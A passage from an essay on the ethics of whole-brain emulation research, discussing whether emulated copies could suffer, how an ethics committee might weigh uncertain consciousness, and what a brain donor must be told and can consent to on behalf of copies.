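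That advantage is easy to lose. Without recordings from the donor's living brain to guide them, engineers might adjust the model until the copy talks like the donor, and then even a functionalist should give its complaints less weight. They could also adjust the model until the complaints stop, which wouldn't show that the pain had stopped.

### Suffering without saying so

Birch's book opens with Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For around five months she had cycles of sleep and waking but didn't respond to anyone. Doctors presumed she was unconscious, so they didn't explain the breathing tube and feeding tube they gave her. Later, using a keyboard, she described the suctioning of her mouth: "I tried to hold my breath to get away from all the pain."

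An emulation could easily suffer without being able to say so. To complain, it needs language, enough memory to form a sentence, and a working connection to a speaker or a screen. It may need much less to suffer. Birch proposes that researchers should take the possibility of sentience seriously in laboratory-grown brain tissue if it has a functioning brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, or an artificial equivalent. A partial emulation might have such an equivalent long before it could speak.

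Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) question such a low bar. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Birch's book and two others, they ask why Birch treats theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain as credible but dismisses some other theories as speculative. This is a fair challenge to his rule, because the midbrain is part of the brainstem. But a committee doesn't need to accept the midbrain theories to see that an emulation's silence is poor evidence that it isn't in pain.

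The 12 test runs are the most worrying part of the protocol for this reason. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first Emma is too disordered to have beliefs or desires. Later she enters something like a dream or psychosis, probably with emotions and sensations but no coherent stream of thought. She thinks clearly only after much more adjustment. A model of one donor shouldn't start as scrambled as Emma, but the test runs use incomplete versions because the staff expect faults.

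Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher at the time who had long written on the ethics of emulation, warns in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that we would have a duty to look after. A committee that considers only the finished copies may therefore miss the worst suffering in the study. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, compares the first conscious machines to infants with severe mental disabilities, whom no decent ethics committee would let scientists create on purpose. He adds that the machines would have nobody to represent them on a committee.

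### Sandberg's rule and the alternatives

To handle this uncertainty, Sandberg (2014) proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* that researchers should assume that any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system and treat it correspondingly" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). They would treat an emulated mouse like a laboratory mouse. If the emulation is human, the committee would ask whether it would let the researchers do the same thing to the donor.

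Sandberg only says "could", so a committee can apply the rule without believing that emulations are conscious or choosing between Block and the functionalists. The rule still binds a laboratory even if the copy never complained.

But the rule applies equally whether the chance of consciousness is 5% or 50%. The right comparison for a partial test run is also unclear, since the donor never lived with half a brain. The closest match is probably a patient with severe brain damage who can't communicate. Sandberg recognises that this could get expensive, because if it would be wrong to withdraw life support from such a patient, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Laboratories could end up with large numbers of "patients" and no realistic chance of curing them.

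The committee could instead weigh the harm by its probability, multiplying the estimated suffering if the emulation were conscious by the chance that it is. This seems sensible, since small chances then add little weight, but no experiment can establish the chance, and two honest members might put it at 5% and 50%. With enough copies, even a minute chance could outweigh everything else. The committee could limit this by disregarding chances below a threshold. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the preprint of the paper about Emma, assume that a system merits moral consideration if there is a "non-negligible probability" that it has interests of its own.

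Birch also starts with a threshold, but his doesn't require an exact probability. The committee first asks whether the emulation is a "sentience candidate", meaning that there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify the risks and design precautions. If it is, the committee has to consider which precautions are proportionate. Birch suggests asking whether a precaution is permissible in principle, whether it reduces the risk enough, whether something less burdensome would work as well, and whether it is consistent with how we treat similar cases. He would put these questions to a panel of ordinary citizens.

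The three full copies would very likely qualify as sentience candidates. Birch thinks that emulating an animal's nervous system neuron by neuron is a clear way to create a sentience candidate if the animal is already one. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he calls such emulation the most obvious route to sentient AI. Whether the test runs would qualify is less clear and would depend on which parts of the brain each version included.

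Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that "err on the side of caution" is incomplete advice, because it depends on which error you most want to avoid. Birch argues that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do more harm than the opposite mistake. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this depends on how often each mistake happens and how bad it is, which is part of the dispute. Someone with Alzheimer's disease who is waiting for a drug could also appeal to caution, and ask the committee not to delay useful research for the sake of a program that may feel nothing. Their objection seems right, so the committee has to consider the harm each precaution would do.

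### The 12 test runs in numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 12 test runs lasts one day on the laboratory's clock at ten times normal speed, for a total of 120 subjective days. Suppose also that the versions, if they are conscious, spend half of that time, or 60 days, in severe distress. A slower way of testing would prevent 90% of the distress but take six more months. Suppose the committee decides that the results are worth at most ten expected days of severe distress.

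| | 5% chance of consciousness | 50% chance of consciousness | Sandberg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs as planned | 3 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Slower testing | 0.3 days | 3 days | 6 days |

A committee that weighs distress by the probability that the emulation can suffer would approve the runs as planned at 5% and insist on the slower testing at 50%. It would switch at about 17%, where the expected distress reaches ten days. Under Sandberg's rule, the committee counts the full 60 days whatever the probability, so it would always insist on the slower testing.

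These conclusions depend on the ten-day limit, which is high for subjects who never agreed to take part. If the committee lowered it to one day, even a 5% chance that the emulation can suffer would rule out the runs as planned, and the slower testing would also fail under Sandberg's rule.

The committee should also ask what the 5% means. If the doubt is about whether any program can feel, either all 12 runs are conscious or none is, and there is a 95% chance that none of them hurts anyone. If the doubt is about whether each version includes the right parts, and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one is conscious is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The expected distress is three days in both cases, but a member who mainly wants to avoid hurting anybody should be far more worried by the second.

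If the emulation feels nothing, the slower testing protects nobody and delays the research, and any treatment it might produce, by six months. If there is a 5% chance that the emulation can suffer, the laboratory would wait about 67 days for each expected day of distress prevented, compared with less than seven days if the chance is 50%. If there were no slower method, Sandberg's rule would prevent the whole study, and if the stopped versions counted as patients, the laboratory might have to pay to look after them indefinitely.

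A six-month delay seems reasonable even at a 5% chance of consciousness, because human emulation is probably decades away and the brain can wait. Giving up the research altogether at those odds would be much harder to justify. The full copies pose a greater risk, however, because they would live through 900 subjective days between them. At a 5% chance of consciousness, they would reach the ten-day limit if they spent 200 of those days, a little over a fifth, in severe distress.

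## What must the brain donor be told and agree to?

Even if the emulation feels nothing, and the donor is the only person with interests to protect, the donor would have to agree to much more than the example protocol's form mentions. Somebody who signs up for "research including computer modelling" has agreed to give their brain to science, and probably to have it scanned, but not to let a laboratory run their whole mind on a computer, because nobody told them that it might.

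Nothing can hurt or embarrass the donor after death. But most people think it matters whether we do what the dead asked of us, which is why courts enforce wills. The donor was also alive when they signed, and might have refused if they had known more.

### What the donor would need to know

The closest precedent is the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read a complete set of human DNA, which also asked volunteers for information they could not later take back. In 1996 its American funders, including the U.S. Department of Energy, issued the *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing*. It required researchers to tell donors that they could not withdraw their DNA sequence once it was in public use, that there might be unforeseen risks, and that some risks might extend to their families.

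A brain donor would need to know all of that and more:

1. The scan destroys the brain, so there will be no second attempt and nothing to return to the family.
2. A working emulation could expose anything the donor remembers, including things they never told anyone.
3. Once the laboratory has shared the scan, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.
4. People may use the scan decades from now for purposes that nobody can list today.
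5. Running the scan may produce a mind that remembers being the donor and believes that it is the donor. The form should state how many copies the laboratory plans, what it will do to them, and what happens to them at the end.
6. The donor should not expect to survive.

The genome precedent is least useful on privacy. The project planned to protect its donors by combining many people's DNA in the published sequence, but combining many brains wouldn't produce an emulation of any one person. Feygin and colleagues conclude that the first brain donor can't have confidentiality. They expect the donor to face unwanted fame, and perhaps attacks from people who object to artificial life. If the donor is dead, the family will have to deal with both.

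The warning about survival is necessary because many people who want to preserve their brains hope to wake up again. Feygin and colleagues describe the donor's benefit as a form of immortality, but the laboratory in the example protocol offers only a 30-day experiment followed by storage. The preservation might also fail. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) asked 334 American doctors about an ideal case, in which a team preserves a patient within minutes and later finds the brain intact down to the synapses. The median estimate was a 25.5% chance that enough memory and personality remained for revival to be possible, even in the distant future. Most of these doctors don't work on the problem, so their estimates are guesses, but a donor should be told how low they are.

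In *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*, which concerns laboratory-grown brain organoids, Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2024) accept that people may choose to take on uncertainty, but think that very high uncertainty could make their consent invalid. This seems too strict if the researchers are frank about what they don't know. The first volunteers for a new drug don't know what it will do to them either, and we generally think they can agree to take it. But people can't accept a possibility they have never heard of, so the brain donor's consent form has to say that the experiment might create a mind.

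Kataoka and colleagues also argue that donors should be told how researchers will protect an organoid that might be conscious. Otherwise, a donor could unknowingly contribute to unethical research. A brain donor has at least as much reason to ask how researchers will protect the emulation, whether or not the donor's consent could bind it.

### Brains that people gave for "research"

Tissue banks often ask for broad consent, in which the donor agrees to a range of future studies without knowing what they will be. This is sensible for most research, because hardly anyone minds whether their tissue is used to study Parkinson's disease or strokes, and contacting every donor about every study would be slow and expensive.

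The law professor Hank Greely, whom Kataoka and colleagues cite, thinks broad consent is not enough for "controversial uses", including brain organoids. He thinks researchers should go back to the donors and ask. But Hoppe, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain organoid code of conduct*, note that most tissue banks don't mention organoids when they ask for consent, and that removing donors' names makes it hard to ask them again.

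Surveys suggest that donors' answers would vary widely. Researchers asked people in Japan whether they would give cells to an institution that used broad consent, after explaining that the cells might be used in brain organoid research. According to *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, 15% were willing, 36% were not, and 37% said it depended. Of the 64 people who explained what it depended on, 19 wanted to know what the research was and what it was for. In a smaller Dutch study that Kataoka and colleagues describe, many of the 28 people interviewed would donate if they had enough information, but moral concerns emerged when interviewers raised the possibility of consciousness.

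These people were thinking about a few cells and a piece of tissue the size of a pea. Some might feel better about an emulation, since it sounds more like living on, but others would surely feel much worse. A laboratory can't tell how a donor who has already died would have felt.

It can't reliably find out from the family either. *Consent for Brain Tissue Donation after Intracerebral Haemorrhage*, a study of requests for brain donation after a type of stroke, found that some families refused because they didn't know what the patient would have wanted. A family that doesn't know whether the patient would have donated to an ordinary brain bank is unlikely to know whether the patient would have agreed to emulation.

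The genome rules had a loophole that a committee should not copy. They let laboratories keep using older DNA samples if the donors gave fresh consent, but exempted samples from people who were dead or anonymous. For preserved brains, the same exemption would cover every donor. The exemption may already have mattered for DNA. Records examined for Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024) suggest that one early sample came from the body of someone who died by suicide at 19. The relatives had offered the body for scientific use in general but had not agreed to its use in the genome project, and DNA from that sample is in the published draft genome.

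The bank can still use these brains for everything the donors would have recognised as brain research, and there is plenty of time to find donors who have agreed to emulation. This answers a researcher who might object that people gave these brains to be useful and that leaving them in a freezer respects nobody.

### Does "computer modelling" cover an emulation?

The donor in the example protocol agreed to computer modelling, and an emulation is literally a computer model. A laboratory would probably rely on this as consent to emulation, and the genome project shows how far such an argument can go.

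In 1997, 20 volunteers in Buffalo, New York, gave blood for the Human Genome Project. The researchers wrote on the consent form that they expected no more than 10% of the final sequence to come from any one donor. A year later, the project's leaders wanted to take most of the sequence from one man, known only as RP11. Francis Collins, one of the two officials who had approved the donor rules, pointed out to colleagues that the word "expect" did not strictly forbid this and asked, "how far can we push this?"

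About 74% of the draft human genome came from one anonymous donor, known as RP11, who probably still doesn't know. He was one of ten men whose names were kept in a locked cabinet, but the hospital's ethics board voted unanimously against trying to identify him and ask for his consent again. The board reasoned that what donors had been told to expect was not a guarantee, that a search could threaten RP11's anonymity, and that delaying medical benefits would itself be unethical.

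Paul Appelbaum, a specialist in medical ethics at Columbia University, told Undark that a reasonable person would have understood the form to mean that the researchers intended to use no more than 10%. That seems the right way to read a consent form, which should cover only what a reasonable donor would have thought they were agreeing to, even if the wording could be read more broadly.

The example protocol fails that standard. A reasonable person who reads "computer modelling" will think of scientists simulating a disease or a brain circuit. They would be astonished to learn that the laboratory meant to run three copies of them for 300 subjective days each. Several experts doubted that RP11 had suffered any concrete harm, since a DNA sequence is hard to trace to a person without a matching sample. An emulation that knows the donor's name and address would be much easier to trace.

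The timing of the consent also matters, because a living donor can still ask questions and change their mind.

| Donor | What the consent covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A living donor who has read the whole protocol | Every act the researchers have described, until the donor withdraws | Uses that nobody has thought of yet |
| A donor who agreed to "research including computer modelling" and then died | Obtaining the brain, probably scanning it and mapping the wiring, and modelling particular circuits | The 12 test runs, the three copies, the experiments on them, and archiving |
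| A banked brain that somebody gave for "research" | Storage, slicing and imaging for ordinary brain research | A complete scan made for emulation, and everything after it |

A better form would ask about each act separately. A donor could agree to a wiring map but refuse to let anyone run it as an emulation, or allow one copy but not three. For uses nobody can foresee, Hoppe and colleagues discuss "consent for governance", in which donors are told who will oversee the material later and by what rules. This would suit a brain that may be stored for 40 years before it is used. But it should settle only the details, and only for donors who have already agreed to emulation. If the form never mentioned emulation, a later committee would make the donor's most important decision for them.

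### When preservation depends on how the donor dies

An ordinary death damages the brain. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer who donated samples of his brain to preservation research. His brain was short of oxygen for two days before he was legally dead, and another three hours passed before the team began pumping in the preserving chemicals. A laboratory that wants an accurate emulation would much rather be present when the heart stops, which is easiest if someone has arranged the time of death.

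In 2018 the American company Nectome proposed to put terminally ill customers under anaesthetic and pump embalming chemicals into them while they were still alive, according to Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome the 100 fatal brain freeze startup* (2018). Nectome's co-founder Robert McIntyre said "the user experience will be identical to physician-assisted suicide", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*. MIT ended its contract with the company. The preservation itself would kill the donor, and in most places the donor's signed consent would not make that legal.

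Nectome now waits until the customer is legally dead. Its plan relies on Oregon's Death With Dignity Act, which lets terminally ill adults get a prescription for lethal drugs, according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026). Hoodline reports that ethicists worry about consent when a company combines assisted dying with a commercial service.

Many doctors are open to taking steps toward preservation before the patient dies. In Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey, 70.7% would allow a dying patient to have a blood thinner purely to improve the preservation. For patients who have taken the lethal drugs and lost consciousness, 44.3% thought it should be legal to start preservation before the heart stops, and 28.8% did not. Two of the survey's three authors also wrote the *Biostasis* roadmap, so they are hardly neutral, but the doctors' answers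 still show that the idea isn't fringe. A committee would need separate consent for each of these steps, since none treats the patient's illness.

The greater danger is that somebody dies earlier than they otherwise would. McKenzie and colleagues insist that any decision about the timing must be the person's own, but preservation gives people a new reason to die sooner. Every month, someone with Alzheimer's disease loses more of what they want to preserve, and they may also lose the capacity to consent. Oregon's assisted-dying law would usually exclude them, because it requires both a prognosis of six months or less and the capacity to decide, but a committee elsewhere might have no such rule.

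A temporary discount can add to the pressure to decide quickly. In *Nectome*, an account of his visit to the company, Harms, who bought two preservations, reports that they were on sale for as little as $20,000 until the end of April 2026, a theoretical discount of 92%. Such a deadline, though normal for ordinary goods, is a bad way to get consent from someone who is dying, even if the customer can wait years to use what they have bought.

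As a safeguard, the patient could decide about assisted dying first, with doctors who have no connection to the laboratory, and discuss preservation only afterwards. But many patients will have read about preservation before they see any doctor, so the doctors should also ask whether the patient would still want to die now if preservation weren't available. If the patient says no, the offer of preservation is shortening their life, and a committee shouldn't let the laboratory treat the death as outside its responsibility.

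### Choosing the first donor

Feygin and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme for choosing a donor. They would advertise as widely as possible, in many countries, and accept only volunteers between 21 and 65. Applicants would then take a series of personality tests, which the researchers would make rather tedious to put off anyone who wasn't serious. The finalists would live with each other and the research team for as long as the project could afford. During that time they would learn what emulation involves and could withdraw.

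They would exclude members of the research team and their immediate families, people convicted of violent crimes, and anyone who has had a stroke, a significant brain injury or dementia. They would also exclude people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder.

The long stay comes partly from NASA's training of the first astronauts. The ban on staff comes from the genome project, which warned in its rules that laboratory workers might feel pressure to donate. Pieter de Jong, who built several of the project's DNA collections, told Undark that in 1993 he thought it wrong to ask his own workers for samples, so he and a visiting colleague gave blood themselves. De Jong's DNA turned out to make up more than 9% of the draft genome.

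Feygin and colleagues would have a candidate live with the research team for months. This departs from the genome rules, which barred the scientists who prepared the DNA from any contact with donors and left recruitment and consent to others. The stay would give candidates time to think, but also time to become friends with people who badly want them to agree. It is a good idea if independent staff run it.

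The scheme also seems to assume that the donor may go on living afterwards, since it includes lifelong support, but with today's methods the brain must come from someone who has died. If the age and health limits apply at death, the laboratory needs people who die by 65 with undamaged brains. Some will die in accidents, after which a coroner may order an autopsy. The easiest donors to plan for would be terminally ill people who choose assisted dying. The selection rules could therefore steer the laboratory towards the donors whose consent is hardest to protect.

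The psychiatric exclusions are unfair as a test of who can consent, because many people with bipolar disorder are able to make this decision and a doctor can assess them individually. The exclusions make more sense as protection for the emulation, since the laboratory might have no way to treat a copy that became manic or psychotic. But then it is odd that the list doesn't name chronic pain or severe depression. Excluding people with dementia also shuts out patients with a disease that emulation is supposed to help cure, and a laboratory that wanted to study Alzheimer's would have to give it to a copy of a healthy person.

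Feygin and colleagues would also like a donor who is averse to conflict and whose character "could be considered passive". They give public safety as the reason, because they expect emulations to become far more intelligent than people. If they are right, everyone has an interest in the donor being kind. But kindness and passivity are different traits, and passivity mostly helps the laboratory. A donor who hates conflict is less likely to withdraw when the team is counting on them. If the emulation can suffer after all, a passive one may be less likely to complain.

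Feygin and colleagues also want a donor who can recognise and describe their own feelings, which would help the emulation a great deal. A committee should also require a donor who is able to say no, and look for evidence that they have refused things when it was awkward to do so.

### The people in the donor's memories

Feygin and colleagues would ask the people closest to the donor for consent and offer them care afterwards. The genome rules gave relatives much less, requiring researchers to warn the donor about risks to the family but not to ask for the family's consent.

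Relatives have a stronger claim over a donated brain than over donated DNA, because a genome might reveal that a woman has a raised risk of cancer, but her father's memories might contain everything she ever told him in confidence. Still, giving a veto to everyone the donor remembers would make the research impossible, and giving one to the immediate family would let an estranged brother overrule a competent adult. We also let people publish memoirs about their former spouses without permission, though a memoirist chooses what to include and his ex-wife can argue with him about it, whereas a dead donor has no control over what the laboratory finds.

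The best compromise is probably to tell the donor's partner and children while the donor is alive, so that they can raise objections with the only person who can still change the plan. The laboratory should also promise not to question the copies about living people, and to keep its records of what the copies say closed while those people are alive. The rule should bind the staff rather than the copies, because limiting what the copies may talk about would be a serious restriction if they turn out to be people.

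A donor's consent can't release her from a duty to keep other people's secrets. A psychotherapist's memories, for example, include things that hundreds of patients told her because she was bound to keep them private. A committee would have good reason to turn her down as a donor, even if she were willing.

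## Can the donor consent for the copy?

Suppose the laboratory fixes the consent form. The donor reads the whole protocol and agrees in writing to the scan, the 12 test runs, the three copies, the 30 days of experiments and the archive. She dies, and years later a copy wakes up and remembers signing. But the copy didn't exist when she signed, and the experiments will be done on the copy, not on her.

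A committee normally wants consent from whoever bears the risk. The laboratory could argue that the copy is the donor, that the donor may decide for the copy as a parent does for a child, that the copy would have agreed, or that the staff can ask it once it is awake. Each argument has some merit, but none justifies the whole protocol.

### If the copy is the donor

If the copy is the donor, the donor's consent is its own, just as the promises you made last week are still yours. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) sets out the main views on whether a person survives being copied. On a biological view, a person survives only if their brain or body does, so the copy is somebody new. On a psychological view, a person survives if their mental states, such as memories, continue in the right way, so the copy may well be the donor.

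Chalmers gives an argument for each side. In one, a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, so there are now two of him, BioDave and DigiDave. We would naturally say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn him into Dave.

Suppose instead that surgeons gradually replace Dave's brain with electronic parts, like that of the woman with the toothache, at 1% a month. After 100 months nothing biological is left, yet he did not seem to die in any month. If he survives that, he should survive the same process over a few hours, or a few seconds, and then it is hard to see why replacing everything at once would kill him. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate to have his own brain destroyed and uploaded.

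Other philosophers are split too. A 2009 survey that Chalmers cites included a question about a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Of the respondents, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive this, and 31% thought the person would die. In a more recent survey, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death.

People who work on preserving the dead are more confident. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a questionnaire that 22 of the 46 invited practitioners filled in between April and June 2025. One question was whether an ideal emulation would be a revival that allowed their experience to continue.

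| Answer | Number of practitioners | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

The survey sample is tiny and consists mostly of people who have spent years in the field, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists. The survey is better evidence of what a donor might believe when she signs than of whether she would survive.

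The claim that a copy is the donor is harder to defend when there is more than one copy. If copies A and B are both identical to the donor, they must be identical to each other, yet A can be in pain while B isn't.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had an answer to this, which Chalmers applies to uploading. Suppose surgeons put the left half of a man's brain into one body and the right half into another, and both halves go on working well. Parfit thought that the man is not identical to either resulting person but has a special relation, R, to both, and that R is what matters in survival. Unlike identity, R can hold between one person and several later ones. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for someone who believes that people survive uploading.

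If consent also passes down through R, then all three copies have agreed to the experiment, which is the best outcome for the laboratory. But volunteers can withdraw after a study has started, so the copies would inherit that right along with the consent. They might also disagree about whether to continue. The laboratory might want three copies so that it can give A and B Alzheimer's disease, treat only A, and leave C healthy for comparison. If B then asks to stop, the staff could not reasonably answer that A is happy to continue, even though both remember signing the same consent form.

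Another theory holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. A single copy of a dead donor would qualify. Three equally good copies would tie, and the donor would presumably survive as none of them. So a copy could lose its claim to have consented because someone had started another equally good copy elsewhere. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this, and the same objection seems to apply to consent.

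A more radical idea is that one person can exist in several places. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes types from tokens. A library with three copies of *Emma* has three tokens of one type. He thinks uploading preserves the type but not the token. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. This doesn't help the laboratory much, because an abstract object can't feel pain. If anyone suffers in the experiment, it will be a particular running copy, so the committee needs that copy's agreement.

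### If the donor decides as a parent would

If the copy is somebody new, the donor can't have given its consent, but she might still be allowed to decide for it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares emulations to very young children, because both depend on other people for their survival. But an emulation with an adult's mind might stay that dependent for its entire existence. Airline passengers also depend on others for their survival, but they choose to, whereas an emulation can't accept or refuse being created.

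Nobody consents to being born either, and Chomanski doesn't think that creating a vulnerable being is always wrong. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but a man named Balthasar will control a device in the child's body that can change the child's personality or kill the child. Accepting the offer seems fine if Balthasar can be trusted completely, but it is clearly wrong if he lives in a world where people enjoy cruelty. Chomanski thinks that in the real world, whether accepting is wrong depends largely on whether institutions can keep people like Balthasar from abusing their power.

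That is a sensible way to think about creating somebody. But the laboratory also wants to experiment on whoever it creates, and the law gives parents much less freedom to consent to experiments on a child than to have a child.

In research covered by the American federal rules, parents can generally enrol a child in a study that won't benefit the child only if the risk is minimal, roughly what the child would meet in daily life or at a routine check-up. The risk may be slightly higher if the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about a condition the child has. Anything riskier needs special approval from the federal government. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act sets a similar limit for adults who can't consent. Outside drug trials, a study that won't benefit them must concern their own condition or a similar one and carry negligible risk.

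None of these rules was written for emulations, but they show that we usually let one person volunteer another for very little. Giving a healthy mind Alzheimer's disease far exceeds minimal risk. The laboratory couldn't rely on the exception for studying a patient's own condition either, because the copy wouldn't have the disease until the staff induced it. At most, a donor acting as a parent could agree to conversation and some harmless tests, and even those might not justify keeping somebody in a virtual room for 300 subjective days.

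A parent can also see that a child is frightened and take the child home. The donor will be dead, so somebody else would have to notice when a copy is frightened and withdraw it from the experiment.

A supporter of the experiment might reply that the donor is much better placed to consent than a parent, who has to guess what a baby will grow up to value. The copy will have the donor's values, so she knows exactly what they will be.

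### If the copy would have agreed

When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask the family what the patient would have wanted. A donor's own views should be much better evidence of what a copy would want, at least at the moment it wakes. One respondent in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues wrote that "Identity is as identity does." A faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about being emulated would be enthusiastic too, but if the person had philosophical doubts, the emulation would probably be unhappy to learn what it was.

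Sharing the donor's values doesn't guarantee that the copy would make the same choice, because people also decide based on their circumstances, and the copy's are very different. The donor was dying and thought she had nothing to lose from the experiment. The copy, which isn't dying, faces a month in a laboratory that will feel like ten, then storage in an archive, with no promise that anyone will wake it. The donor's husband may have remarried or died. If a technician takes a minute to type a reply, the wait feels like ten minutes to the copy.

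Some of the donor's wishes also mean something different when the copy has them. Suppose five colleagues agree to draw lots for who will work on Christmas Day. The loser may still think the draw was fair and that somebody has to work, yet badly want to stay at home. Similarly, the donor wanted a copy of herself to take part in an experiment, but the copy has to decide whether to take part itself.

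The donor's own view of identity can make this worse. If she thinks the copy will be somebody else, she can easily agree, since nothing will happen to her. But the copy will wake up with the same view and conclude that it is somebody else and never agreed to anything. If she thinks she will wake up as the copy, the copy will probably accept her signature as its own, though it may also be the more disappointed of the two copies if she was hoping for a second life.

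Predictions of whether a copy would consent will get worse as the experiment goes on. Feygin and colleagues assume that an emulation begins as an exact replica of the donor and is then shaped by its own experiences. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three copies has a 90% chance of agreeing. If they wake up in identical conditions, they will probably give the same answer, so the chance of any refusal is about 10%. If their experiences have since made their answers independent, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

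The donor's views can help a committee predict whether her copy would agree to the experiment, but the prediction is mainly useful as a reason not to go ahead. If the idea of being emulated horrified the donor, the committee can be fairly sure it would horrify her copy too, and should refuse. If she was keen, the copy might not mind, but even a good prediction that the copy would agree is not the copy's consent, particularly when the laboratory could soon ask for it.

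### If the laboratory asks after waking

Once the copy is awake, the laboratory should explain the situation and ask for its consent before beginning the experiments. But the copy's answer comes too late to justify waking it. If it says it wishes nobody had woken it, the staff can't undo that. They can only switch it off, and it may not want that either.

Doctors sometimes treat an unconscious patient and explain later, because the patient already exists and may die without treatment. A stored scan contains nobody who needs rescuing, so this reasoning doesn't justify waking a copy and asking for its consent afterwards. Someone who believes that the copy is the donor will say that waking it is the treatment she asked for. But then her earlier consent justifies the waking, and asking the copy afterwards adds nothing to that justification.

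A copy's saying that it is glad to be awake also wouldn't amount to consent. Most people are glad to have been born, though they never consented to it. But the copy's answer would be excellent evidence about whether to wake another from the same scan. The laboratory should therefore start one copy, ask it, and wait for a considered answer before starting the other two. The example protocol starts all three together, so if waking them is a mistake, it will affect three copies instead of one.

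The copy may also be unable to answer freely. Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability under which someone is vulnerable if they need something to flourish and can get it from only one source, which is free to refuse. A copy would depend on the laboratory in this way for everything, including its ability to think. If it believes that the staff will switch it off for refusing, it will probably say yes.

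If a copy refused, the laboratory could also start a new one from the original scan and put the question more persuasively, repeating this until a copy agreed. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of getting a yes, the chance of at least one yes in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The copy that agreed would honestly report that the staff had asked it once and that it had said yes. So a committee should insist on hearing every answer that any copy from the scan has given, including the refusals.

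### Can anyone bind a later self?

The laboratory might want the donor to promise that her copies won't back out. People sometimes bind themselves in advance. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder may sign an instruction, while she is well, asking doctors to treat her during a manic episode even if she objects, and some legal systems will uphold it. This can be justified because the illness causes her to object, the treatment is for her own good, and she can cancel the instruction once she is well. A copy, by contrast, might object with a clear head to an experiment meant to help other people.

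Consent can be valid even if it can't be withdrawn later. A kidney donor can't have the kidney back, but they can change their mind until the operation starts, and the surgeons don't need to do anything more to them afterwards. The brain scan is similar, so the donor can reasonably give irrevocable consent to it. The experiments are different because the laboratory would keep doing things to somebody for 30 days. American research rules require investigators to tell volunteers that they can stop taking part at any time without penalty. If the donor couldn't give up that right for herself, it is hard to see how she could give it up for her copies.

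Feygin and colleagues worry about the opposite case, where a living donor regrets being uploaded but can't switch off the emulation because ethical rules protect it. Such protection is hard on the donor, but it seems right if the emulation might be somebody. She should be able to stop the laboratory from making more copies, but not to end one that already exists and wants to go on.

The short story "Lena", by the writer qntm, is a good thought experiment about a donor who loses control of his scan, though it isn't evidence of what would really happen. It is written as an encyclopedia article from the future. Miguel Acevedo, a researcher, agrees to be scanned, and his becomes the first brain scan that runs properly. Other people begin sharing it without his permission, and he goes to court and loses. By the end of his life he wants every copy deleted, but people go on running them in enormous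 numbers, largely as cheap labour.

Every new copy of Acevedo wakes up in his state of mind on the day of the scan, excited about the project and eager to help, regardless of his later regrets. Users mislead the copies about the date, because a copy that learns how much time has passed is less cooperative. If a committee asked only whether each new copy was willing, the answer might always be yes, so the committee also has to ask what the copy has been told.

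qntm's story "Lena" shows why a donor's consent should have an expiry date and a list of permitted uses. The example protocol has neither for its archive, so somebody could restart the copies in 40 years and point to the same signature. According to *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion, qntm later wrote that "Lena" isn't about uploading. A commenter there regretted that earlier readers had mostly discussed hypothetical uploads and hardly mentioned what the story said about the present day.

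### The contract that the copy never signed

Feygin and colleagues want an emulation to be "accountable for its deliverables" but leave open whether the donor's contract would bind it. Under present law it almost certainly wouldn't. An emulation that isn't a legal person can't owe anybody anything, and if it is a new legal person, the donor and the laboratory can't create duties for it by signing a contract with each other.

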